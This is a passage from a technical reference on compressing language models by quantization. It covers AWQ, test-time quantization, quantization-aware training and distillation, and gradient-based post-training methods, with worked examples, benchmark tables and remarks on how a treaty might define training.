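A layer multiplies each weight by an activation, so weight errors in channels with large activations change the output most. Keeping those weights in 16 bits would reduce the error, but a layer that mixes 16-bit and 3-bit weights is awkward to run on a chip. AWQ gets a similar benefit by scaling up those weights before rounding and scaling down their activations to match.

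The four weights rounded earlier in this reference (0.34, −0.80, 0.13 and 0.54, with a scale of 0.10) show why this works. Suppose the first channel's activation is 10. Plain rounding turns 0.34 into 0.30, so the output is off by 0.4. If we first double the weight and halve the activation, 0.68 rounds to 0.70, and the output is 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 instead of 3.4, which is off by only 0.1. −0.80 still has the largest magnitude in the group, so the scale stays the same and the other three weights round as before.

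Scaling a weight up too far harms the rest of its group. Multiplying 0.34 by 4 gives 1.36, which becomes the new largest weight and raises the quantization scale to 0.17 for all four weights. On OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, while multiplying them by 4 cut it to 12.36.

To balance the two effects, AWQ looks for the scaling factors s that minimize

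‖Q(W · diag(s)) · diag(s)⁻¹ · X − WX‖

Q stands for rounding to the grid, and diag(s) multiplies each channel's weights by that channel's factor. This is the layer reconstruction error again (without the square, which makes no difference to where the minimum lies). Lin and colleagues couldn't apply ordinary gradient descent, because rounding has no useful derivative. They found that approximate gradients gave unstable results. So they restricted the factors to

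s = s_X^α

where s_X is the average size of each channel's activations on the calibration text. Only α remains to be found. AWQ tests 20 values between 0 and 1 for each layer and keeps the one with the lowest error. An α of 0 means no scaling at all.

AWQ then clips the weights by lowering the maximum that sets a group's scale. This caps the largest weights but gives the others a finer grid. AWQ chooses the cap that minimizes the squared error from quantization.

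### AWQ's results and the overfitting claim

In the original tests on Llama 2, AWQ gave lower perplexity than GPTQ at every size, though the differences were tiny at 4 bits. The GPTQ figures below are for a version that reorders the columns.

| Llama 2 | Original | 4 bits, RTN | 4 bits, GPTQ | 4 bits, AWQ | 3 bits, RTN | 3 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 5.47 | 5.73 | 5.63 | 5.60 | 6.66 | 6.42 | 6.24 |
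| 13 billion | 4.88 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.32 |
| 70 billion | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.98 | 3.86 | 3.74 |

Developers can also combine AWQ with GPTQ. At 2 bits, GPTQ alone gave OPT-2.7B a perplexity of 28.15, and applying AWQ's scaling first lowered it to 25.70.

Lin and colleagues claim that AWQ prevents overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the calibration sample that don't hold for other text, because it uses neither backpropagation nor regression, their term for the way GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for errors. AWQ measures only the average size of each channel's activations. In their tests, it did better with 16 calibration sequences than GPTQ did with 192, and its results worsened less when the calibration text didn't match the test text. They also quantized a 7-billion-parameter programming model that solved 38.5% of problems on the first attempt.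 At 4 bits, it solved 32.0% with GPTQ, 37.5% with plain rounding and 40.6% with AWQ.

The argument is plausible because choosing among 20 values of α leaves little room to fit noise, but "prevents" is too strong because the activation averages still depend on the sample. *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* (2026) reports AWQ perplexities between 8.01 and 8.21 for Qwen2.5-7B with 16 to 128 calibration samples, and more data did not steadily improve the results. In *TTQ*, Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang (2026) found a much larger effect from changing the calibration text for Qwen3-4B at 3 bits. Average perplexity on three test texts was 21.2 after calibration on Wikipedia articles and 26.6 after calibration on newspaper text, compared with 19.4 for the original model.

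AWQ doesn't always beat GPTQ. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models at 4 bits, and AWQ did better on all but DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which sends each token through only some of its weights. On that model, AWQ reduced average benchmark accuracy from 58.2% to 53.7%, while GPTQ reduced it to 57.1%. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports a similar gap for one of its models at 3 bits, where AWQ lost 5.3 points and GPTQ lost 2.8.

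### What the data determines in each method

Zhao and colleagues write the SmoothQuant and AWQ scaling factors as two cases of one formula, a power of an activation statistic divided by a power of a weight statistic. SmoothQuant uses the maximum for both statistics, while AWQ uses the average activation and no weight statistic.

GPTQ uses far more of the calibration data than SmoothQuant or AWQ. Koike-Akino and colleagues point out that AWQ in effect keeps only the diagonal of XXᵀ, as Optimal Brain Damage did with its own Hessian, and so ignores how the inputs vary together. The table compares the three methods for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million weights.

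| | SmoothQuant | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on the calibration data | 4,096 maximums | 4,096 averages, plus the layer's error for each α | a matrix of 16.8 million entries |
| What the data determines | one scaling factor per channel | one scaling factor per channel, picked by a search | the rounding of every weight |
| How each weight reaches the grid | nearest value after scaling | nearest value after scaling and clipping | nearest value after corrections for earlier errors |
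| Minimizes error on the data? | no, apart from the choice of α | yes, over 20 candidates | yes, one column at a time |

The scaling factors are few, but they affect nearly all the weights. Each one multiplies a column of 4,096 weights and can change the integers the file stores for them.

AWQ performs a search in the ordinary sense of the word. It produces 20 versions of each layer, measures the error of each on data and keeps the best, whereas GPTQ does not compare complete solutions. If "other search/learning methods" in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers any search over weights guided by data, AWQ fits the phrase better than GPTQ, even though the data has much less influence on its result. SmoothQuant would fall outside the phrase, except perhaps for the few trials that set α.

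### Quantizing again for every prompt

The methods described so far finish before anyone uses the model. In March 2026, Koike-Akino and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories proposed test-time quantization (TTQ). TTQ repeats a simplified form of AWQ while the model is running and uses the user's prompt as the calibration data. It therefore needs no calibration text in advance and avoids the risk that such text will differ from what users write.

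When a prompt reaches a layer, TTQ does the following:

1. Measure the size of the prompt's activations in each channel, and compute a scaling factor from it.
2. Multiply the layer's original weights by these factors.
3. Set a new scale for each group of weights, and round them to the grid.
4. Divide the activations by the same factors, and multiply them by the new weights.

TTQ fixes α beforehand because there is no time to search for it during use. Koike-Akino and colleagues compared many settings on the OPT models and found that an α of about 0.5 to 0.75 usually worked best. They also found that AWQ's plain average was a poor measure of a channel's size, so they replaced it with a measure based on squared activations, both in TTQ and in the version of AWQ they compared it with.

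For a layer with d′ outputs and a prompt of T tokens, the extra arithmetic is roughly

1/d′ + 3/T

as a fraction of the layer's normal work. With 4,096 outputs and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.3%. For a single token it would be about 300%, so requantizing makes sense only when the chip can spread the cost over many tokens.

The speedup comes after requantizing, when the model generates its answer with the smaller weights. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, one 16-bit layer of Qwen3-32B, processing one token at a time, handled about 10,800 tokens per second. The same layer reached 72,300 with AWQ and 67,400 with TTQ. These speeds can hardly include the requantizing, since reading the original weights would take about as long as running the 16-bit layer.

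The next table gives average perplexities on the three test texts at 3 bits. The AWQ column shows the range over three choices of calibration text.

| Model | Original | RTN | AWQ | TTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 17.0 | 27.2 | 18.0–18.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2 | 162.8 | 28.2–30.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 28.6 | 21.2–26.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1 | 18.4 | 15.2–15.4 | 15.0 |

TTQ's advantage over well-calibrated AWQ is small here, and TTQ is slightly behind on OPT-1.3B. At 4 bits the two are nearly equal. At 2 bits TTQ is clearly better on Qwen3-8B (32.3 against 37.6 for the best AWQ version), but neither comes close to the original model. A second version of TTQ adds a small uncompressed correction to each layer, which improves most results. The comparison may also slightly favor TTQ, because if the test runs each text through the model in a single pass, as is usual, TTQ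 adapts the weights to the same text the model then has to predict.

TTQ also loses much of quantization's memory saving. In the published code, each layer keeps its original weights so that it can requantize them, and the chip has to hold the quantized copy as well.

Serving a model with TTQ changes the weights it computes with. This undermines the test of whether the weights have changed, which assumes that ordinary use doesn't change them. If a treaty counted every data-dependent weight change as training, each prompt to a service using TTQ would start a training run. But TTQ computes each new set of weights from the same originals, so nothing from one user's prompt carries over to the next.

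## How does quantization-aware training differ?

GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant quantize a finished model once. Quantization-aware training (QAT) instead rounds the weights in every forward pass, so the weights adapt to the rounding over many small updates.

### One step of QAT

QAT keeps two versions of each weight. The master weight is a high-precision number, usually with 32 bits, and training updates it. The rounded weight lies on the grid, and the model computes with it. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, describe a procedure that amounts to these steps:

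1. Round each master weight to the grid.
2. Run a batch of training text through the model, using the rounded weights.
3. Compute the loss from the model's final output.
4. Run the backward pass to find how the loss depends on each rounded weight.
5. Use that gradient to update the master weight.
6. Discard the rounded weights and start again with new text.

During training, the chip usually still calculates in higher precision but uses only numbers that the grid allows, so engineers call this "fake quantization".

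Step 5 needs a workaround because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. As a master weight rises, its rounded value stays constant and then jumps. The backward pass multiplies slopes together, so a zero slope would make the gradient zero and no weight would ever change. QAT therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if its slope were 1 and passes the gradient through unchanged. The usual exception is a weight beyond the edge of the grid, which gets a gradient of zero. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) replaces the constant slope with a better approximation, but the straight-through estimator remains the most common choice.

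Suppose a model has only one weight, the 0.34 from the group rounded earlier, where grid values are 0.10 apart. The input is always 1, and the correct output is 0.38. The loss is the squared error, and each update subtracts 0.02 times the gradient from the master weight.

| Update | Master weight | Rounded weight | Loss | Gradient | New master weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3400 | 0.30 | 0.0064 | −0.16 | 0.3432 |
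| 2 | 0.3432 | 0.30 | 0.0064 | −0.16 | 0.3464 |
| 3 | 0.3464 | 0.30 | 0.0064 | −0.16 | 0.3496 |
| 4 | 0.3496 | 0.30 | 0.0064 | −0.16 | 0.3528 |
| 5 | 0.3528 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | +0.04 | 0.3520 |

The first three updates have no effect on the output. The fourth takes the master weight past 0.35, so the rounded weight changes from 0.30 to 0.40. Without a master weight this could never happen, because the first update would move 0.30 to 0.3032, which rounds back to 0.30.

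Real updates are much smaller. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001. With the usual optimizer, that is roughly the most a weight moves in one update. Near 0.34, the 16-bit numbers that most models use are about 0.002 apart, so such an update would leave even a 16-bit master weight unchanged.

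In the example, the rounded weight keeps switching between 0.30 and 0.40, since neither value gives 0.38. At 0.40 the output is slightly too high, so the gradient changes sign, and after four more updates the weight flips back to 0.30. Song and colleagues describe this oscillation as a cause of unstable training at very low bit widths. Some methods dampen it or freeze the weights that flip too often.

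The straight-through estimator also introduces an error. In the first update, it computes the gradient at 0.30 but applies it to a master weight of 0.34. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, argue that this mismatch is why QAT ends with a higher loss than full-precision training on the same data. Their remedy borrows from PTQ. At every step, QUASAR tries 15 clipping ranges for each group of weights, fits the best scale and offset for each range, and keeps the version with the smallest error, counting errors more heavily in weights with large recent gradients. The search adds only 1.4% to the time per step.

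### QAT and GPTQ side by side

| | GPTQ | QAT |
|---|---|---|
| Where it measures error | at each layer's output | at the whole model's output |
| Target | the original layer's outputs | new labels, or the original model's predictions |
| How it changes weights | one sweep, rounding each weight once | many updates, with weights free to flip back and forth |
| What guides the changes | one Hessian per layer | a new gradient at every step |
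| Extra numbers it stores | the Hessian of the current layer | a master weight, a gradient and optimizer state for every weight |
| Data | about 262,000 tokens | from hundreds of millions of tokens to a whole pretraining run |

QAT measures the loss at the end of the model, so unlike GPTQ, it can train later layers to compensate for rounding errors in earlier ones and give little weight to errors that barely affect the model's predictions. This requires a backward pass through every layer at every step.

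QAT also keeps measuring how changes to the weights affect the model's loss as it updates them, whereas GPTQ uses the same Hessian for a layer throughout. Zhang and colleagues point out that as GPTQ rounds more columns, further changes affect the loss differently, so GPTQ's corrections become less accurate.

Adam, the usual optimizer, takes a lot of memory because it keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. At 32 bits each, the master weight and the two averages need 12 bytes per weight, or 96 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with the 4.6 GB that Liu and colleagues report for GPTQ.

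Training with 4-bit arithmetic is not necessarily QAT. Nvidia trained Dory1.0-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 4.5 trillion tokens using 4-bit multiplications, because this made training about 20% faster. Training then continued in 16 bits. Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Dory1.0-4B* that quantizing the finished model to 4 bits with simple PTQ still reduced its accuracy, and that they had to train it further to recover the loss. Xin and colleagues draw the same distinction between quantized training, which also rounds gradients to save time, and QAT, which keeps gradients precise and prepares the model to run with rounded weights.

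### QAT from scratch

Developers can round weights from the start of pretraining. The BitNet models are the best-known examples. Song and colleagues trace the approach from a 2023 model whose weights took only two values to a 2024 version with three (−1, 0 and 1). Three values need about 1.58 bits per weight, the base-2 logarithm of 3. Researchers later tried starting in 16 bits and switching to 1.58 bits partway through, and found that the timing of the switch matters.

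A model like this is trained to predict the next token in the training text, as in any other pretraining. It has no full-precision original to match, and its only high-precision weights are the master weights, so a treaty drafter would have no reason to treat its training as compression.

### QAT as a late stage on ordinary data

A developer can also train a model normally and add QAT near the end. *FP4 All the Way* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens with 4-bit arithmetic throughout. Its final loss was slightly higher than a 16-bit model's. Training on a further 20 billion tokens from the same dataset, with 4 bits in the forward pass and 16 in the backward pass, closed the gap.

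QAT on new data can teach a model new skills while it compresses the weights. Counathe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a collection of mathematical reasoning, comparing QAT with ordinary 16-bit training followed by PTQ. The 16-bit training raised the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 24.2% to 46.1% before quantization.

| Method | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training, then RTN | 40.8 | 0.2 |
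| 16-bit training, then AWQ | 42.5 | 0.5 |
| 16-bit training, then GPTQ | 44.1 | 0.6 |
| Standard QAT | 45.1 | 18.7 |
| QUASAR | 45.1 | 29.6 |

A single QAT run produced a 4-bit model that scored almost twice as high as the 16-bit model it started from. GPTQ can't do this because it can at best reproduce the outputs of the model it quantizes.

### Quantization-aware distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. In quantization-aware distillation (QAD), the teacher is the original full-precision model and the student is its quantized copy. QAD differs from other QAT only in its loss, and it still uses master weights and a backward pass.

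Suppose three words could come next in a text. The original model gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the quantized copy gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The word that actually follows is the second one. Ordinary QAT uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct word:

−ln(0.30) = 1.20

The original model would score −ln(0.20) = 1.61, so on this text the damaged copy looks better than the original. QAT will push the 30% higher still. QAD instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's:

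0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.027

This is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so QAD pushes the 30% back toward 20% whichever word came next.

Xin and colleagues at Nvidia compared the two losses on Llama Nemotron Super V1, a 49-billion-parameter model. They trained a 4-bit version with each loss, on about 300 million tokens, and tested both versions on other samples from the same dataset.

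| Version | KL divergence from the original | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits) | 0 | 0.408 |
| QAT | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| QAD | 0.004 | 0.416 |

QAT recovered everything that quantization had lost in cross-entropy, but its predictions were quite different from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Xin and colleagues conclude that QAT was "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage". QAD matched the labels slightly less well but stayed very close to the original model.

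The difference also shows up on benchmarks. The next table includes scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the quantized versions use Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4.

| Model | QAD tokens | Test | Original | PTQ | QAT | QAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49 billion) | 0.3 billion | AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
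| Nemotron Nano V2 (9 billion) | 6 billion | AIME 2025 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7 billion) | 0.8 billion | AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | 2.5 billion | GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 |

QAT did worse than PTQ on three of the four models, and AceReason shows why. Its developers had first trained it on worked examples and then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The QAT run used only the worked examples, so it moved the model back toward its weaker state before reinforcement learning. Repeating every training stage with rounded weights might have avoided this but would have been far more complicated. On a model with only one stage of fine-tuning, QAT and QAD did about equally well.

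QAD depends surprisingly little on what the training text contains. AceReason, a model that solves mathematics and programming problems, scored 62.0 on the AIME 2025 mathematics test after QAD on programming data alone, the same as with both kinds of data. When the original model generated the training text, QAD worked slightly better on most tests if Xin and colleagues left the wrong answers in. Even training on random tokens gave an AIME score of 60.0, slightly above PTQ, though the model scored slightly below PTQ on two other tests. Using a larger, more capable model as the teacher gave worse results than using the original model.

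This makes the text's role in QAD similar to its role in GPTQ. It mainly serves to produce outputs from the original model for the quantized copy to match. Both methods are meant to preserve an existing model. A treaty that defined training by the techniques used would cover QAD and might leave out GPTQ, while one that defined it by whether the model learns anything new would probably treat the two alike. However, *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) notes that developers sometimes add a small cross-entropy term to the QAD loss, which trains the quantized model on the correct labels as well as the original model's outputs.

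### How much QAT improves on PTQ

Counathe and colleagues also compared PTQ with QAD on a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The original model averaged 68.4 over eight tests of reasoning, programming and long documents.

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 62.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| AWQ | 64.8 | 48.1 | 1.0 |
| GPTQ | 65.7 | 54.1 | 1.8 |
| Standard QAD | 65.2 | 55.0 | 20.5 |
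| QAD with QUASAR | 66.1 | 59.5 | 34.8 |

At 4 bits, GPTQ and QAD perform almost equally well. At 2 bits, all three PTQ methods produce useless models, while the better QAD version keeps about half of the original score. The comparison leaves out the strongest PTQ methods for 2 and 3 bits, which use more elaborate grids and make the model run more slowly.

The near-tie at 4 bits doesn't hold for every model. With both weights and activations in 4 bits, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 39.4 on ten tests after GPTQ and 52.6 after standard QAD, compared with 60.9 for the original. The GPTQ version was closer to the original in KL divergence (0.029 against 0.033), but it often failed to finish long answers. On the older Qwen3-8B, GPTQ scored slightly higher than QAD, 37.5 against 36.6.

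Results for Google's QAT releases are also mixed. Google's June 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, reports higher quality than standard PTQ. Counathe and colleagues tested one of these models, Gemma 4 E4B, in Q4_0, a popular 4-bit format. Google's QAT version averaged 35.6, compared with 30.6 for plain rounding. But a PTQ method that uses calibration data to estimate each weight's importance reached 35.2, and its predictions were closer to the original model's. In a different 4-bit format, QUASAR scored 35.8 after five hours of distillation on about 600 million tokens, while Google's version scored 34.0.

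Developers can also make a model easier to quantize without QAT. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, applied GPTQ to hundreds of checkpoints that other developers had saved while training open models. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant for most of its 11 trillion training tokens, then rose sharply once the developers began to reduce the learning rate. In their own small-scale experiments, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that keeping the learning rate higher reduced the damage, and that averaging several checkpoints could also help. These results suggest that the learning rate matters more than the amount of data, which complicates Zheng and colleagues' suspicion that more thorough training makes a model harder to round.

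### Released models

Many developers apply QAT as a separate stage after all other training, as Google did for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical run of 5,000 updates that train the model to match the unquantized model's probabilities, so the method Google calls QAT is a form of distillation. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, April 2025) reports that QAT made the increase in perplexity from 4-bit quantization 54% smaller. The largest Gemma 3 model shrank from 54 GB to 14.1 GB, small enough for a gaming graphics card.

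Google released QAT versions of Gemma 4 two months after the original models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a Q4_0 version and a phone version that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights. Counathe and colleagues note that Google has not disclosed the data or computing power it used.

Google applied QAT while fine-tuning an earlier EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns text into lists of numbers for use in search. For the next version, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), it moved QAT to a separate distillation stage at the end, which used fewer resources and on some tests brought the quantized model closer to the original.

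Nvidia has used QAD on several released Nemotron models and, in November 2026, on Dory1.0-4B. The 8-bit version of Dory needed only PTQ. For the 4-bit and 5-bit versions, Fishman and colleagues ran QAD on a sample of 10 billion tokens from the model's earlier fine-tuning data. Each run took 12 hours on 128 chips.

Other developers build QAT into post-training, the second stage of training. Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The company explains that quantization often hurts reasoning models badly because they write very long answers. During post-training, Moonshot rounded the model's expert weights to 4 bits. These weights make up most of the model, and each token passes through only some of them. The company says that this rounding roughly doubled generation speed, and it published all its benchmark results for the 4-bit model. In January 2026, LMSYS (2026)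 reproduced the approach in slime, a framework for reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the most detailed account. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the predictions of more than ten of these specialists. QAT ran during this post-training:

1. The system rounds the 32-bit master copies of the expert weights to 4 bits, then converts them to an 8-bit format for computation, with no further loss.
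2. The backward pass computes gradients for these weights and applies them directly to the master copies, as the straight-through estimator requires.
3. When the model generates answers for reinforcement learning, it uses real 4-bit weights, so it behaves exactly as it will for users.

The training updates that improved the model's problem-solving also fitted its weights to the quantization grid. DeepSeek never had a finished full-precision model to compress. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) finds the same general approach in the leading open models of 2025 and 2026, whose developers trained them to compensate for rounding errors instead of adjusting the weights afterward.

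QAD on a finished model is fairly easy for a treaty to isolate because it has its own beginning, end and token count. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4 have no separate compression run to exempt, but their post-training would count as training with or without the rounding. The greater risk is an exemption broad enough to cover anything called quantization. A developer could then train a base model on mathematics with rounded weights, as Counathe and colleagues did, and describe the result as a compressed copy.

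## Which methods lie between calibration and training?

GPTQ makes no backward pass and QAT makes one at every step, but many methods fall between them. Most of these are called post-training quantization (PTQ). *GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi et al., 2025) explains that PTQ methods do not retrain the entire model. By that description, PTQ includes both methods that never compute a gradient and methods that make thousands of gradient updates to each part of the model. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most like training.

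### Corrections without gradients

EoRA, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2024, leaves the quantized weights alone and adds new weights beside them. If W is the original weight matrix and Ŵ the quantized one, EoRA looks for two thin matrices, B and A, that solve

minimize ||WX − (Ŵ + BA)X||²

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, B might have 64 columns and A 64 rows. Together they hold about 524,000 numbers, 3% of the layer's 16.8 million weights. Engineers call this a low-rank correction. EoRA finds the best B and A directly with a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, so it needs no gradient. But it adds parameters and fits them to data. A LoRA adapter has matrices of the same shape, but developers train them by gradient descent, often to teach a model a new task.

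### Gradients that only measure

GPTQ's objective treats all of a layer's outputs as equally important. GuidedQuant corrects this with a single backward pass. It runs the calibration text through the whole model, computes the final loss, and works backward to find the gradient of that loss with respect to every layer output. The objective for a layer then becomes

minimize the sum of (gradient × (original output − quantized output))²

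over all tokens and outputs. An output whose gradient is ten times larger counts a hundred times as much. Strictly, each output would need its own Hessian, which is far too much to store, so Kim and colleagues average the squared gradients within a few groups of outputs. GPTQ or a similar algorithm then rounds the weights as usual, using the new Hessians.

GuidedQuant uses gradients only to steer the rounding algorithm away from the most harmful errors, and it takes no gradient steps. In their weight-only tests, Kim and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens, 16 times as many as the original GPTQ. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 2 bits, adding GuidedQuant to a strong existing method lowered perplexity from 6.82 to 6.11, compared with 5.12 for the unquantized model.

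YAQA, which Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025) present in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, is designed to keep the model's predictions close to the original in KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum of zero for the original model, so its gradient there is also zero. A gradient step from the original weights would leave them unchanged, but gradients can still be used to measure how steeply the divergence rises as the weights change.

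Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, and a single number z controls the balance between them. YAQA picks a "correct" word at random, using the model's own probabilities. If it picks the likely word, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is −0.2. If it picks the other, the gradient is 0.8. The average gradient is

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

but the average squared gradient is

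0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

This is the second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to z. YAQA needs the calibration text only as input, because the model supplies the labels.

YAQA uses these gradients to build two matrices for each layer. One covers the inputs, like GPTQ's Hessian, and the other covers the outputs. YAQA can therefore compensate for a rounding error in one row of weights by changing another row, which GPTQ can't do. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, YAQA reduced the KL divergence from 0.356 with GPTQ to 0.241 at 2 bits, and from 0.019 to 0.013 at 4 bits. Tseng and colleagues used about 130 million tokens for their best version, though they report that about 4 million still gave state-of-the-art results.

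### Learning which way to round

AdaRound uses gradient descent, but only to decide whether each weight rounds up or down. In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) began by rounding the first layer of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, to 4 bits in 100 random ways, with each weight more likely to go to the nearer grid value. Of the 100 versions, 48 were more accurate than round-to-nearest, which scored 52.3%, and the best reached 63.1%.

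Trying every combination is impossible, so AdaRound makes the choice continuous. It rounds each weight down and adds a fraction h of one grid step:

soft weight = scale × (integer below + h)

An h of 0 means rounding down, and an h of 1 means rounding up. AdaRound looks for the values of h that minimize

||f(Wx) − f(W̃x̂)||² + λ × sum of (1 − |2h − 1|^β)

W̃ holds the soft weights, and f is the function that the network applies to the layer's output. The original layer receives the original inputs x, while the soft layer receives x̂, the inputs it gets from the layers already quantized. AdaRound therefore corrects errors from earlier layers, as Birnick recommends for GPTQ.

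The second term penalizes leaving a weight between grid values, with strength λ. The penalty is 0 when h is 0 or 1 and largest when h is 0.5. At first β is high, which makes the penalty almost flat, so the fractions can move freely to reduce the error. AdaRound then lowers β, and the penalty pushes each fraction to 0 or 1.

The two-weight row from the GPTQ example shows the effect, if we change the second weight from 0.4 to 0.45 and leave f out:

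| Stored integers | Layer reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 (round-to-nearest) | 0.687 |
| 0, 1 | 0.067 |
| 1, 0 | 0.077 |
| 1, 1 | 1.257 |

The fractions start at 0.4 and 0.45, where the error is zero but the penalty is high. Because the two inputs usually rise and fall together, lowering both fractions would quickly increase the error, while lowering one and raising the other would increase it much less. With a suitable λ, the fractions move apart until they reach 0 and 1, the best of the four choices.

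Nagel and colleagues ran 10,000 updates with Adam on 1,024 unlabeled images. With all its layers at 4 bits, ResNet18 scored 68.6%, compared with 69.7% for the original and 24.0% for round-to-nearest. They also tried the straight-through estimator from QAT, which is closer to ordinary training and lets weights move more than one grid step. It reached only 66.6%.

AdaRound came out two years before GPTQ, and several later methods extend it. BRECQ learns the same kind of rounding choices but measures error at the output of a block of layers, so its backward pass must run through the whole block. *Post-Training Quantization for Cross-Platform Learned Image Compression* (2022) applied BRECQ to networks that compress images, with 20,000 updates per block. For one network, quantization made the compressed files 1.33% larger without learned rounding, 0.74% larger with AdaRound and 0.66% larger with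 BRECQ. For another, AdaRound and BRECQ tied. *VisionMX* (2026) still learns rounding choices block by block, for image models, and can adjust some of the layers' other parameters at the same time.

AutoRound, from Intel, adapts the idea to language models. It adds a small offset to each weight before rounding and learns the offset by gradient descent, again one block at a time. The weight of 0.34 in the earlier example is 3.4 grid steps, which rounds to 3, but an offset of 0.12 steps raises it to 3.52, which rounds to 4. AutoRound uses only the sign of each gradient, so all the offsets move by the same amount in each update.

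### Learned scales and rotations

SmoothQuant calculates its scaling factors from a formula, and AWQ chooses its factors by testing 20 candidates. OmniQuant uses gradient descent to find similar factors and the limits for clipping weights. It works block by block, reducing the difference between the quantized block's outputs and the original's.

Other methods rotate the weights before rounding and undo the rotation when the model runs. Turning the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7), so the outlier disappears and both values fit a finer grid. QuaRot uses random rotations, which require no data. SpinQuant learns its rotations by gradient descent on the quantized model's final loss, with a backward pass through every layer. Without rounding, the rotations would cancel out and leave the model's outputs unchanged, so SpinQuant can learn very little from the calibration text except how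 to reduce rounding errors.

A quantization method can also use gradient descent without any text. *CafeQ*, by Sun and colleagues, presents a calibration-free method that multiplies each weight matrix by a second matrix before rounding, and learns the second matrix by gradient descent. The loss, an upper limit on the expected rounding error, depends only on the weights. For one layer type in the smallest Gemma 2 model, the average relative error was 0.176 with plain rounding, 0.155 with random transformations and 0.094 with learned ones.

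### Moving the weights themselves

Some PTQ methods use gradients to change the weights directly. Liu, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2025), in *AWP*, do this without a backward pass. The gradient of the layer reconstruction error has a simple formula:

gradient = −2(W − Ŵ)XXᵀ

AWP starts from the rounded weights, takes a step against this gradient and rounds again. After ten such steps, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 6.55 at 4 bits, compared with 6.64 for AWQ and 9.95 for GPTQ. At 2 bits all three methods gave useless models, and AWP's was the worst.

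G2PTQ, from September 2026, adds gradient information to GPTQ's own updates. It measures error at the output of a whole Transformer block instead of a single layer. For every block except the last, it minimizes

||quantized block's output − original block's output||² / 2d

where d is the number of outputs. For the last block it minimizes the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The faster version works as follows:

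1. Run the calibration text through the next block and make two backward passes through that block alone, one for the gradient g and one to estimate the Hessian H.
2. Round one column of a weight matrix.
3. Shift the remaining weights to compensate for the rounding error, as GPTQ does.
4. Shift them again to reduce the error that the gradient reveals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the block is on the grid, then go on to the next block.

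After rounding weight q, the total change to its row is

change = GPTQ's correction + β × [(gH⁻¹)_q / [H⁻¹]_qq × (row q of H⁻¹) − gH⁻¹]

The last term, −gH⁻¹, moves the weights to the point where the estimated slope is zero. The term before it cancels any change this would make to weight q, which must stay on the grid. The factor β, between 0 and 1, keeps the move small enough for the estimate to remain reliable.

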